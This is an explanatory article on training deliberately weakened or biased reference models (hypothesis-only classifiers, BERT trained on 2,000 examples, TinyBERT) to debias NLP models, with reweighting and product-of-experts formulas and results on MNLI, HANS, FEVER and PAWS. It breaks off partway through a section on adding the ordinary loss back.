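# Training weak models on purpose to obtain a biased reference model

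## What a biased reference model is and how it is used

A biased reference model is a machine-learning model that researchers train to show a bias, so that they can use its predictions to detect, avoid or study the same bias in a stronger model, the main model. Most such models today are ordinary networks that someone has weakened on purpose, with too little data, too few parameters or too little training. (The "reference model" of preference training, a frozen copy that keeps a chatbot from drifting, is something else.)

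Much of the early work targeted two biases in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A model reads both sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). A second sentence containing "not", "no" or "never" tends to be a contradiction, and one that reuses the words of the first tends to be an entailment. A model can therefore label many pairs correctly by spotting negations and counting shared words. But it then mislabels pairs such as "I love dogs" and "I don't love cats", where the second sentence contains "don't" but doesn't contradict the first.

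Negation and word overlap are dataset biases here, meaning features that predict the label in the training data but are not part of the intended task and may not predict the label elsewhere. A pair is bias-aligned if the bias gives the right label and bias-conflicting if it gives the wrong one. He, Zha and Wang (2019) formalize this in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* by splitting an input x into biased features b(x) and a remainder g(x) that has a stable connection with the label y. They assume that the two parts are independent given the label. The biased features may be just as common at test time as in training, but p(y | b(x)), the probability of each label given those features, changes. Deleting the features does not solve the problem, because removing "not" from a sentence changes its meaning.

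### MNLI, BERT and HANS

Williams, Nangia and Bowman collected MNLI's 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of English, including telephone calls, travel guides and government reports (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017). They showed a crowd worker a sentence from an existing text, the premise, and asked for three new sentences, the hypotheses: one definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. The biases probably come from this procedure, because a worker can quickly write a false sentence by negating the premise or a true one by dropping a few of its words.

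BERT is a language model from Google. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained it on unlabelled text, then adapted it to each task by adding one output layer and training further on labelled examples (fine-tuning). BERT reached 86.7 percent accuracy on MNLI, a record at the time. The "base" version, with 110 million parameters, gets about 84 percent and is the main model in most of the experiments below. Both figures are in-distribution accuracy, measured on test data from the same source as the training data.

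HANS is a challenge set, a test set that a model must fail if it relies on a given bias. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated its 30,000 pairs from templates. In every pair the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, but in half of the pairs the premise does not entail the hypothesis, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50 percent. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", and "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

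The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI, including BERT, came close to doing that. Their accuracy on the bias-conflicting half was below 10 percent in most cases. BERT did better in some cases (39 percent where the premise joins two people with "and") but got 0 percent where the two sentences swap subject and object. Little in the training data discourages the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI examples that support it and 261 that contradict it, and 133 of those 261 have a negation only in the premise, so a model can handle them with a second crude rule.

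HANS scores also vary from run to run. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 26.7 percent on the bias-conflicting half over six runs of ordinary BERT training, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. A gain of two or three points from a single run is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

### Models with the bias built in by hand

The first biased reference models were made weak on purpose by withholding part of the input. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 53.9 percent on MNLI, where always guessing the most common label gives 35.4 percent. Without the premise there is nothing to infer from, so the classifier should have done no better than that guess.

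They then split the test set into an "easy" subset of examples that the classifier got right and a "hard" subset of the rest. The best of the three full models they compared scored 87.6 percent on the easy subset and 64.1 percent on the hard one. Gururangan and colleagues warned against deleting the easy examples from the training data. If one removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which gives the dataset a new bias. He and colleagues tried deletion as a baseline and saw in-distribution accuracy drop markedly.

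In 2019, three groups left the examples unchanged and changed the training instead. He, Zha and Wang built three biased models for MNLI: a BERT that saw only the hypothesis (52.5 percent accuracy), a bag-of-words model that ignored word order (66.1 percent), and a classifier on handcrafted features such as shared words, negation and difference in length (65.4 percent). Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used a linear classifier on five measures of word overlap to target HANS. Training with this classifier raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4 percent to between 67.9 and 69.2 percent with the two methods explained below, and lowered its accuracy on MNLI by about one point. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained the biased model and the main model at the same time and reported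 a gain of 7.4 points on HANS.

All of this works only if someone already knows the bias. Clark and colleagues had to design a different biased model for each task: shared words for HANS, the type of question for questions about images, and a keyword search for reading comprehension. The reading comprehension results show how much the designer's knowledge matters. The challenge set adds misleading sentences to a passage, and those sentences never repeat a pronoun or number from the question. When Clark and colleagues made the keyword search skip pronouns and numbers, their best method scored 51.8 on the more difficult version of the test, compared with 48.3 without that adjustment and 42.5 for an untreated model. They acknowledge as a caveat that they tuned that method on the test set because they had no other suitable data.

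New datasets also bring new biases to look for. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also score high on inference data generated by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's data did much better on other models' data than on SNLI, the human-written predecessor of MNLI, so text from different models may share patterns that crowd workers' text lacks.

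The hand-built approach is still used. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) pairs its main model with a hypothesis-only reference model. That reference model is most confident on contradictions, and its top cues are "not", "nobody", "no" and "never", much as in 2018. The measured benefit on SNLI is small, with accuracy dropping by 0.20 percentage points without the method.

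### Letting a weakened model find the bias

In 2020 two groups independently proposed training a biased reference model without prior knowledge of the bias. They hypothesized that a model weakened so that it can learn only a little would find the easy patterns on its own. If a dataset contained a shortcut, the model would learn it, and its confident mistakes would identify the examples on which the shortcut fails.

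The idea depends on networks learning simple patterns first. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, tested this with an artificial bias. They put a number in front of the hypothesis in 30 percent of MNLI's training examples. The number encoded the correct label in 60 to 90 percent of these examples, depending on the run. They fine-tuned BERT on the whole dataset and tracked its accuracy on two test sets, one in which the number was always right and one in which it was always wrong. Within the first 10,000 training steps, BERT's accuracy reached 100 percent on the first set and fell to almost zero on the second. The effect was clearer when the number was more reliable in training.

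A single token in a fixed place is about the easiest kind of pattern to learn, and real biases are messier. Utama and colleagues' training curves for unmodified MNLI show that early in ordinary training, a quarter of the examples in a batch already had a loss below 0.1, while most of the others still had a high loss. BERT was therefore learning some examples far faster than the rest, and they suggest that bias may be the reason. They also cite Arpit and colleagues (2017), who observed the same early preference for simple patterns in other kinds of network.

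There is fair evidence for the order of learning, but it does not show that everything a network learns early is a bias. He and colleagues had already seen this problem with their bag-of-words model. Part of its 66 percent score was legitimate, because the words of a sentence convey some of its meaning even without their order.

There are three ways to weaken a reference model. The first is to train it on less data, as Utama and colleagues did when they fine-tuned a copy of BERT on 2,000 examples. The second is to reduce its capacity, the complexity of the functions it can fit, which is usually gauged by the number of parameters. Sanh and colleagues did this by using TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters. The third is to stop training early. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) use "explicit" for the older sort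 of biased model, where a person chooses the features, and "implicit" for models that get their bias from a small model or a small sample. The training methods described below work with both kinds.

### Reweighting and product of experts

Researchers can use a biased reference model to reweight the main model's training examples, or combine the two models during training in a product of experts. They can also leave the main model's training unchanged and subtract the reference model's prediction from the main model's while the main model generates text or images.

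For the two training methods, write b(k) for the probability that the reference gives to label k, p(k) for the main model's probability, and c for the correct label. Reweighting, which Clark and colleagues used as a baseline, multiplies each example's loss by one minus the reference's probability for the correct label:

weight = 1 − b(c)

loss = −(1 − b(c)) · log p(c)

Training examples that the reference model gets wrong, called the error set, keep most of their weight, while those it confidently gets right lose nearly all of it. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues square the weight, which sharpens the contrast.

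A product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

combined(k) = b(k) · p(k) / Σⱼ b(j) · p(j)

loss = −log combined(c)

The loss of the combination updates only the main model. At test time the reference is gone and the main model predicts alone.

If the main model gives each of the three labels a probability of one third at the start of training, multiplying the reference's probabilities by one third changes nothing after rescaling. The combined prediction then equals the reference's own, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of b(c).

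| Reference's probability for the correct label | Product of experts: combined loss | Reweighting: weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.33 (one third) | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |

At 0.95 the main model learns almost nothing under either method. The combined prediction is already right without any contribution from the main model. He and colleagues show that in the limit of a perfect reference, the gradient is exactly zero, so the example has no effect on training.

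When the reference model's probability is one third, it is guessing. The product of experts then reduces to ordinary training, with a loss of 1.10, the same as the main model would have on its own. But reweighting still reduces the loss by a third, even though the reference model's output doesn't indicate a bias.

The main model learns to do without the shortcut from examples like the one in the 0.02 row. One MNLI premise describes a man named Jon who stands in silence, and the hypothesis is "Jon didn't say anything". The label is entailment, but the small reference model of Sanh and colleagues predicted contradiction, in line with the negation bias. Suppose it gave contradiction a probability of 0.97 and entailment 0.02. Reweighting gives this example a weight of 0.98, which is close to normal, and can never give an example more than normal weight. A product of experts pushes the main model's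 score for entailment up about one and a half times as hard as ordinary training would, and pushes the score for contradiction down harder still. The main model must give entailment more than 48 times the probability of contradiction before the combination prefers entailment. As Sanh and colleagues point out, the main model therefore keeps receiving gradient from such an example even after it gets the answer right by itself.

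A synthetic test by Clark and colleagues shows another difference between reweighting and the product of experts. They added a token to each hypothesis that matched the correct label only 3 percent of the time, so it ruled out one label and left the other two open. The reference model gave the correct label a probability of about 50 percent on nearly every example, so the examples all got similar weights. Reweighting raised accuracy on test data with random tokens only from 68.1 to 70.4 percent. The product of experts, which uses the reference model's probabilities for all the labels, reached 77.3 percent, close to the 78.9 percent of a model trained without the bias. On HANS, however, reweighting did slightly better with BERT. They noticed high variance between runs there and could only speculate about the reason.

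The product has a justification in probability theory, and it shows where the method can fail. Split the input into its biased features x_b and everything else, x_r. If the two are independent given the label, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | x) ∝ p(c | x_r) · p(c | x_b) / p(c)

The reference supplies p(c | x_b). When the labels are equally common, p(c) drops out, and the main model has to supply p(c | x_r), the prediction from everything except the bias, for the product to fit the data. This avoids having to construct an input without the bias, which is usually impossible.

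The independence assumption often fails. In another synthetic dataset, Clark and colleagues added a second token that showed when the biased one was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel the reference's prediction in those cases. When used alone at test time, it therefore had the opposite bias: it gave the label favored by the original bias an average probability of 22.5 percent, while an unbiased model would have given it about 33 percent. Clark and colleagues fixed this by letting the main model learn how much weight to give the reference on each input, which raised accuracy from 71.9 to 75.8 percent.

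Both methods tend to lower in-distribution accuracy somewhat, because the shortcut works on test data from the same source and because the main model has fewer examples to learn from when the reference model already handles the easy ones. Clark and colleagues would have preferred a method that makes the main model solve those examples too, without using the bias, but they did not have one.

The main model still represents the bias after this training. Mendelson and Belinkov trained simple classifiers to predict from BERT's internal representations whether all the words of a hypothesis occur in the premise. The classifiers were right 88.8 percent of the time for ordinary BERT and 92.6 percent of the time for a BERT trained against hand-built biased models with the squared weights of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. That training had still raised BERT's accuracy on bias-conflicting overlap examples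 from HANS from 38.9 to 67.4 percent. This fits with the cancelling that Clark and colleagues observed, because a model has to detect word overlap before it can correct for it.

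## Less data: BERT trained on 2,000 examples

In the planted-bias test of Utama and colleagues, the number in front of the hypothesis stood for a label, with 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. BERT relied on it almost completely early in training, but less so as training went on. When the number was right in 90 percent of the marked training examples, the fully trained model scored 97.1 percent on the test set with correct numbers and 61.7 percent on the one with wrong numbers. When it was right in only 60 percent, the scores were 90.9 and 78.5 percent. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI test data was about the same (83.6 and 84.1 percent), so it would not have been possible to tell from an ordinary test how much the model depended on the number.

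A fully trained BERT gets many bias-conflicting examples right, so it is a poor detector of the bias. Training BERT on only 2,000 examples produces a model that makes the mistakes a biased reference model should make on these examples.

### Why an early checkpoint was not enough

A biased reference model can be trained separately on a small dataset or saved as an early copy of the main model. Utama and colleagues found that a BERT that had seen 5,000 examples once, like such an early copy, was too uncertain. It gave most of its chosen labels a probability of around 0.4, barely above the one-third chance of a random guess. A BERT trained on 2,000 examples for three epochs (passes through the data) was much more confident.

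The two models had processed nearly the same number of examples (5,000 and 6,000, counting repeats), so the repetition probably caused the difference between them. A model trained repeatedly on the same few examples can lower its loss by making more confident predictions based on whatever patterns fit those examples.

The reference model's confidence matters because the training methods use its probabilities, not just its chosen label. Suppose it gives its chosen label 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each. Reweighting then multiplies an example's loss by 0.6 if the reference is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong, which hardly changes what the main model learns. If the reference instead gives its chosen label 0.95 and the others 0.025 each, the weights are 0.05 and 0.975. A product of experts also stays close to ordinary training when the reference's probabilities are nearly equal.

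Utama and colleagues therefore looked for a sample size and a number of epochs that met two conditions:

- The reference model's accuracy on training examples it has not seen is about 60 to 70 percent.
- More than 90 percent of its predictions have a confidence above 0.9.

They tried every combination of 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 examples with one to five epochs. They chose 2,000 examples and three epochs for MNLI, and 500 examples and four epochs for Quora Question Pairs, where a model decides whether two questions are duplicates. For FEVER, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient, they used 500 examples and five epochs. The MNLI sample is about half a percent of the training set. It is also the largest size they tried, so a wider search might have found other settings that pass.

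The trained reference model then predicts labels for the rest of the training set. The 2,000 examples it was trained on are excluded because it may have memorized the bias-conflicting ones. It would then label them correctly, which would make them look bias-aligned.

The two conditions also roughly determine the size of the error set. A reference with 60 to 70 percent accuracy gets 30 to 40 percent of the examples wrong, and fewer than 10 percent of its predictions can have low confidence. At least 20 percent of the examples must therefore be confident mistakes, which on MNLI is more than 78,000. McCoy and colleagues found only 261 MNLI examples that contradict the strict form of the overlap rule that HANS tests. The rest of the error set must be examples that conflict with other biases or that a model can't learn to solve from 2,000 others.

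### Results against hand-built reference models

Utama and colleagues used their reference models with reweighting, a product of experts and confidence regularization, a method they had published earlier in 2020. Confidence regularization first trains a "teacher" of the same size as the main model in the ordinary way. The main model then learns to match the teacher's probabilities instead of the labels. On examples that the reference confidently gets right, the method first makes the teacher's probabilities more even, so the main model still learns from these examples but becomes less sure of its answers.

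The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs for the small-sample references. FEVER-Symmetric is a challenge set in which the claim's wording alone, such as "did not", is a much weaker clue to the label.

| Training method | Reference model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 84.5 | 61.5 | 85.6 | 63.1 |
| Reweighting | hand-built | 83.5 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 66.5 |
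| Reweighting | small sample | 81.4 | 68.6 | 87.2 | 65.6 |
| Product of experts | hand-built | 82.9 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 66.2 |
| Product of experts | small sample | 80.7 | 68.5 | 85.4 | 65.3 |
| Confidence regularization | hand-built | 84.5 | 69.1 | 86.4 | 66.2 |
| Confidence regularization | small sample | 83.9 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 66.1 |

On both challenge sets, the small-sample references come within 1.4 points of the hand-built ones, although they were built without specifying which bias to capture. The comparison is rough because Utama and colleagues copied the hand-built results from earlier papers. They credit hand-built reweighting with a gain of 7.7 points on HANS, measured from their own baseline of 61.5. But the result comes from Clark and colleagues, whose untreated BERT scored 62.4, so the gain in the original experiment was 6.8 points, compared with 7.1 for the small-sample reference.

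The HANS averages also don't show how much of the bias remains. In one type of bias-conflicting pair, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise but doesn't follow from it. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced". Ordinary BERT got 7.4 percent of these pairs right. Training the main model with the small-sample reference and a product of experts raised this to 42.2 percent, so it still got most of them wrong.

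With the small-sample reference, in-distribution accuracy on MNLI fell by 3.1 points under reweighting and 3.8 under the product of experts, compared with 1.0 and 1.6 with the hand-built references. The small-sample model picks up several biases and discounts more of the training set than a hand-built model, which discounts only the examples that its one chosen bias solves. Under confidence regularization, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. On FEVER, reweighting with the small-sample reference raised in-distribution accuracy by 1.6 points.

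The losses were largest on the Quora data. In that data, questions that share many words are usually duplicates, and a model can exploit this. The challenge set, PAWS, contains pairs with nearly the same words in a different order. The scores below are F1 scores, which fall when a model misses pairs with a given label or applies the label wrongly.

| Training method | Reference model | Quora duplicates | Quora non-duplicates | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
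|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 87.9 | 92.9 | 48.7 | 17.6 |
| Reweighting | hand-built | 85.5 | 91.9 | 49.7 | 51.2 |
| Reweighting | small sample | 75.7 | 86.7 | 43.7 | 69.9 |
| Confidence regularization | hand-built | 85.0 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 30.9 |
| Confidence regularization | small sample | 83.9 | 90.6 | 49.2 | 33.1 |

Utama and colleagues emphasize that reweighting with the small-sample reference raised the score on PAWS non-duplicates by 52.3 points, compared with 33.6 for the hand-built reference. But it also lowered the scores on PAWS duplicates by 5.0 points and on ordinary Quora duplicates by 12.2. The product of experts shows the same pattern. The main model probably labeled similar questions as duplicates too rarely, so part of the gain may come from a general shift toward the non-duplicate label rather than from better comprehension. Confidence regularization largely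 avoided these losses, but it raised the score on PAWS non-duplicates by only 15.5 points.

A better test of general robustness is to evaluate the main models on other inference datasets without further tuning. Utama and colleagues did this for confidence regularization on four datasets. With the hand-built overlap reference, accuracy rose on two datasets (by 1.2 and 1.4 points) and fell on the other two (by 0.5 and 0.6). With the small-sample reference, it rose on all four, by 3.0 points on one and about half a point on each of the others. This fits the idea that targeting a single bias can push a model toward other biases, but most of these differences are small.

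### Annealing

To recover some of the lost in-distribution accuracy, Utama and colleagues gradually weakened the reference model's influence during training. At step t of T they raised each of its probabilities to a power α and rescaled them to sum to one:

α = 1 − (1 − a) · t / T

b′(k) = b(k)^α / Σⱼ b(j)^α

The power starts at 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and falls linearly to a minimum a, which they set to 0.8. If the reference gives an example's three labels probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and the first label is correct, then by the end of training the 0.95 has become 0.90 and the example's weight under reweighting has doubled from 0.05 to 0.10. If a were 0, all labels would end at one third and every example would count equally, as in ordinary training.

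Annealing recovered roughly 30 percent of the lost accuracy. On MNLI, it raised reweighting from 81.4 to 82.3 percent and the product of experts from 80.7 to 81.9 percent. On Quora duplicates, it raised reweighting from 75.7 to 79.4 percent.

The losses from annealing varied by method. Reweighting did slightly better on HANS with annealing (69.7 percent), but its score on PAWS non-duplicates fell from 69.9 to 61.8. The product of experts lost only 1.7 points on HANS overall, but its accuracy on the pairs like "The actor danced" fell from 42.2 to 28.6 percent, undoing more than a third of the improvement there.

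Utama and colleagues also varied the minimum on the Quora data. Scores on PAWS non-duplicates fell as the minimum was lowered. The drop was acceptable down to 0.6, but at 0 the scores matched those of an untreated model. A main model can therefore learn the shortcut late in training, even after bias-aligned examples have had little weight for a long time. The researchers recommend a minimum of 0.6 or 0.8.

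### Ten random seeds

Random samples of 2,000 examples might contain different biases, and fine-tuned BERT models are known to vary between runs. Utama and colleagues therefore trained ten reference models on MNLI with different samples and starting weights. They tested the models on an easy subset of the MNLI development set, which a hand-built model classifies correctly, and a hard subset, which it misclassifies.

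| Hand-built model that defines the split | Accuracy on easy subset | Accuracy on hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 79–85% | 56–59% |
| Hypothesis only | 72–77% | 48–50% |

Overall accuracy ranged from 61 to 65 percent, except in one run that stayed at 33 percent, the level of random guessing. Utama and colleagues suggest that the sample for that run may have contained too few biased examples. But fine-tuning BERT sometimes fails for other reasons, and one run isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Such a failure is easy to notice, and one can then draw another sample.

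The narrow ranges are good evidence that the recipe gives similar models each time, but weaker evidence that these models rely mainly on bias. Strong models also score higher on the easy subset, and the best full model that Gururangan and colleagues tested showed a gap of about the same size. A model that used only word overlap would get almost everything in the hard overlap subset wrong, but these references got more than half of it right. They may have used other biases there or learned some of the real task.

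### Does the selection rule need prior knowledge?

Utama and colleagues chose the sample size and the number of epochs from the training data alone, without looking at HANS, FEVER-Symmetric or PAWS. Their rule works for unknown biases in the sense that nobody has to name a biased feature to apply it.

But applying the rule requires assuming how strong the bias is. A model that reaches 60 to 70 percent on MNLI performs about as well as the hand-built models of He and colleagues, two of which scored 65 and 66 percent. For a new dataset, nobody knows what accuracy a model could reach using shortcuts alone. The same range also means something different on Quora, which has only two labels, so random guessing gives 50 percent. If one label is common enough, a model that always confidently predicts it would satisfy both conditions without learning anything about the questions.

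The rule also cannot show that a dataset has no serious bias. Even with a perfectly clean dataset, a search over sample sizes might find a confident model with 65 percent accuracy. The examples it predicted correctly would be easy for legitimate reasons, and the main model would learn less from them for no benefit.

Researchers can also reintroduce knowledge of the bias when they choose among versions of the main model. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (2021) reused the MNLI recipe of 2,000 examples and three epochs for its experiments on unknown bias. HANS has no development set, so the paper followed earlier work in selecting models on the HANS test set. For its own method with the 2,000-example reference, it instead took the model from the second-to-last epoch. If the bias were truly unknown, researchers would have no test set like HANS to select on and would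 need a fixed rule like this one.

### Training on fractions of an image dataset

Hu, Tu and Sang (2023), in *Echoes*, tested whether a small part of the data is also enough for a model to learn a bias in images. They used two datasets with two biases each. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, the model had to recognize smiling, and the person's gender and age predicted the answer. In UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures, it had to tell city cars from country cars, and the background and a nearby object predicted the answer. Each bias held in 95 percent of the 8,000 training images. They trained models for 100 epochs on different fractions of the data and measured accuracy on bias-aligned test images.

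| Share of training data | CelebA, bias-aligned accuracy | UrbanCars, bias-aligned accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 86.0% |
| 20% | 94.4% | 85.2% |
| 10% | 94.0% | 80.0% |

With a tenth of the data, accuracy fell by 4.4 points on CelebA and 12.4 on UrbanCars. Hu and colleagues conclude that part of the data is enough to learn the bias. The test supports this only in part, because a model that recognized smiles properly would also score well on bias-aligned images. Determining whether a model learned the bias or learned to recognize smiles also requires its accuracy on bias-conflicting images, which they report only for models trained on the full data. An ordinary model trained that way got 68.5 percent of the bias-conflicting CelebA images right, so it had learned a good deal besides gender and age.

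Models trained for long on all the images memorize the bias-conflicting ones. Within 30 epochs, the error rate on those training images fell sharply, which leaves few images for the error set. Using less data was meant to prevent this, because a model can't memorize images it never sees. In their final method, however, Hu and colleagues trained the reference model on all the images. After each epoch, they halved the weight of the images it misclassified, once its error rate for the class was low enough. The main model used the inverse of these weights. On smiling, this raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst) from 36.0 to 58.7 percent and lowered the average over all groups from 76.0 to 69.5 percent.

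Training on a small dataset does not by itself make a model biased. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, used as little as 10 percent of the data to reduce bias. They scored how hard each example's real and misleading features are to learn, selected informative examples both with and without the misleading features, and trained an ordinary model on them. They report better results than leading debiasing methods. Selecting examples deliberately can change the biases of the full dataset, which a random sample would keep in roughly the same proportions.

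### Later uses of small-sample reference models

Some later work dropped the separate reference model. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) derived the biased predictions from the main model's shallow layers and trained both parts together. They report that this clearly beat other methods on two of three language tasks and kept in-distribution accuracy high. *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models* (2023) also uses the main model's internal structure instead of an extra model, and avoids complicated settings.

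Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *IBADR*, also trained a reference model on a small sample, but used it to create new training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a text-generating model, on 2,000 MNLI examples for three epochs, then used the probability it gave to the correct label as each training example's bias score. They sorted the examples by score into five equal groups, tagged each example with its group, and trained a second GPT-2 Large to write examples for a given tag and label. They then had it write examples for low-bias tags, removed those below a confidence threshold, and added the rest to the training data. After five rounds, the training data had grown from 393,000 examples to about a million.

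At first the generated examples were too similar. In many, the premise was the hypothesis with "not" inserted. Such pairs conflict with the overlap bias, since the two sentences contradict each other despite sharing nearly all their words, but a model can solve them by spotting the negation in the premise. McCoy and colleagues had noticed the same shortcut in MNLI, so the generator had reproduced a known gap in the data. Wang and colleagues responded by choosing at random among the lower-bias tags and updating the reference model in each round with 2,000 examples from the growing pool.

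A BERT trained on the final pool scored 71.7 percent on HANS, compared with 61.2 percent for ordinary training. In-distribution accuracy, measured on MNLI, rose from 83.9 to 85.2 percent instead of falling as it usually does, probably because this method adds examples rather than discounting them, as reweighting does. RoBERTa-large, a stronger main model, also improved on HANS, from 76.4 to 81.7 percent.

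Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, which shows how much the reference contributed. Accuracy on HANS was only 63.1 percent without the bias tags, so generating more text did little by itself. It was 68.9 percent without updates to the reference. They acknowledge that some generated examples may still have wrong labels.

In *DBR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) restricted the reference model's input as well as its training data. They trained a BERT on the full dataset and found the three words in each example that most influenced its output for the correct label. The reference is a small network that receives only BERT's representations of these three words. They trained it for one epoch on 2,000 examples for MNLI and 3,000 for FEVER. The more confident the reference is about an example, the more often the method hides the three words while training the main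 model, which learns to give similar predictions with and without them.

This reference was right on 97 percent of 10,000 other MNLI training examples, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of strong bias. A simpler explanation is that the choice of words may itself reveal the answer, because the BERT that selected them had trained for 12 epochs on these same examples and the selection used their correct labels. Even BERT with the full text gets only about 84 percent on MNLI test data. The reference's 97 percent is also far above the 60 to 70 percent that Utama and colleagues required.

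When trained on MNLI, the resulting main model nevertheless scored 68.6 percent on HANS, the same as Utama and colleagues had reached with reweighting, and kept BERT's 84.5 percent on MNLI itself, where reweighting had dropped to 81.4. On PAWS it improved from 33.5 to 41.8 percent, less than the 57.4 reached with reweighting, but it lost almost nothing on ordinary Quora pairs. It is less clear how much of this is due to the reference. When Li and colleagues hid the three words in every example, without using the reference, the main model still reached 67.4 percent on HANS. The reference made a larger difference on one version of FEVER-Symmetric, where hiding the words every time gave no improvement over ordinary BERT (55.1 percent) and hiding them selectively gave 59.2.

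## A smaller model: TinyBERT as the biased reference

Utama and colleagues weakened BERT by giving it little data, whereas Sanh and colleagues (ICLR 2021) trained a smaller model, TinyBERT, on all the data. TinyBERT has two layers and about 4 million parameters, compared with 12 layers and 110 million parameters for BERT-base, their main model. They fine-tuned TinyBERT on the MNLI training set, froze it, and then trained BERT-base in a product of experts with it. Both models were trained on the same data for three epochs with the same settings.

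This recipe doesn't require choosing a sample size, and the reference predicts labels for the same examples it was trained on. Reusing the training examples is less risky than with a full-sized BERT, because a model with 4 million parameters probably can't memorize many of MNLI's 393,000 training examples.

### What TinyBERT gets wrong

TinyBERT scored 66.9 percent on MNLI. On HANS it got 99.8 percent of the bias-aligned pairs right and 0.4 percent of the bias-conflicting ones, with a standard deviation of less than 0.3 points over six runs. It predicted "entailment" almost every time the hypothesis reused the premise's words.

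HANS tests only this one bias, so Sanh and colleagues also looked at TinyBERT's mistakes on MNLI. They classified by hand 1,000 training examples on which it was most confidently wrong.

| TinyBERT's wrong prediction | Share of all 1,000 errors | Share that also fits a known bias |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 46% | 43% (negation in the hypothesis) |
| Entailment | 51% | 43% (five or more shared words) |
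| Neutral | 3% | – |

Two previously described biases therefore fit 86 percent of the errors. In one example, the premise says that New Kingston has few attractions for visitors, and the hypothesis says that it has many for tourists. The sentences share most of their words, and TinyBERT predicted entailment.

The evidence is stronger for negation than for overlap. About 93 percent of the mistaken contradictions contain a negation, while Mendelson and Belinkov's counts imply that only about 16 percent of MNLI's training hypotheses contain a negative word. There is no such comparison for overlap. Five shared words may be common in MNLI, especially when the premise is long, and Sanh and colleagues don't report how often TinyBERT classifies such pairs correctly.

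They also searched only for biases that were already in the literature. They noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" often appeared with a prediction of contradiction, but did not follow this up. Some of the apparent errors may be labeling errors instead. In one of their examples, the premise is a question about what explains a book's "stunning logical inconsistencies", and the hypothesis is that nothing can explain them. The MNLI label is entailment, which is debatable.

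### Three training regimes

To show what a main model learns from such a reference, Sanh and colleagues analyzed a task with only two labels. Each model then outputs a single number, w for the reference and m for the main model. A positive number favors the correct label, a negative one favors the wrong label, and zero means 50 percent. The product of experts adds the two numbers, and training pushes m toward the correct label with a strength of

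push = 1 − σ(m + w)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns a number into a probability. The table below gives the push for a few values. An output of 4 means 98 percent confidence in the correct label, and −4 means 98 percent confidence in the wrong one.

| Reference | Push if the main model is undecided (m = 0) | Push if the main model is already right (m = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently wrong (w = −4) | 0.98 | 0.50 |
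| Unsure (w = 0) | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Confidently right (w = 4) | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

When the reference model is uncertain about an example, the main model trains on it as usual. If the reference is confident and right, the main model learns almost nothing from the example. If it is confident and wrong, a main model that assigns 98 percent probability to the right answer still gets as large an update as an undecided model would in ordinary training. TinyBERT's predictions on MNLI include many examples of all three cases.

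A recent method with the same name treats confident mistakes differently. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* divides each example's loss by a power of the reference's confidence. As written, the formula does not depend on whether the reference is right, so it reduces the weight of confident mistakes as much as that of confident correct answers. This may be one reason the measured benefit was so small.

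The main model can learn only from mistakes that the weak model makes on the training data. Sanh and colleagues added a number before the hypothesis in 20,000 MNLI training examples, much as Utama and colleagues did. When the number matched the correct label in at least 60 percent of the examples, the product of experts kept its accuracy better than ordinary training did. As the share approached 100 percent, its accuracy fell too, because the number was wrong in very few examples.

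### Adding the ordinary loss back

The product of experts gives the main model little reason to solve bias-aligned examples by itself. Sanh and colleagues therefore also tried a sum of two losses:

loss = −log combined(c) − α · log p(c)

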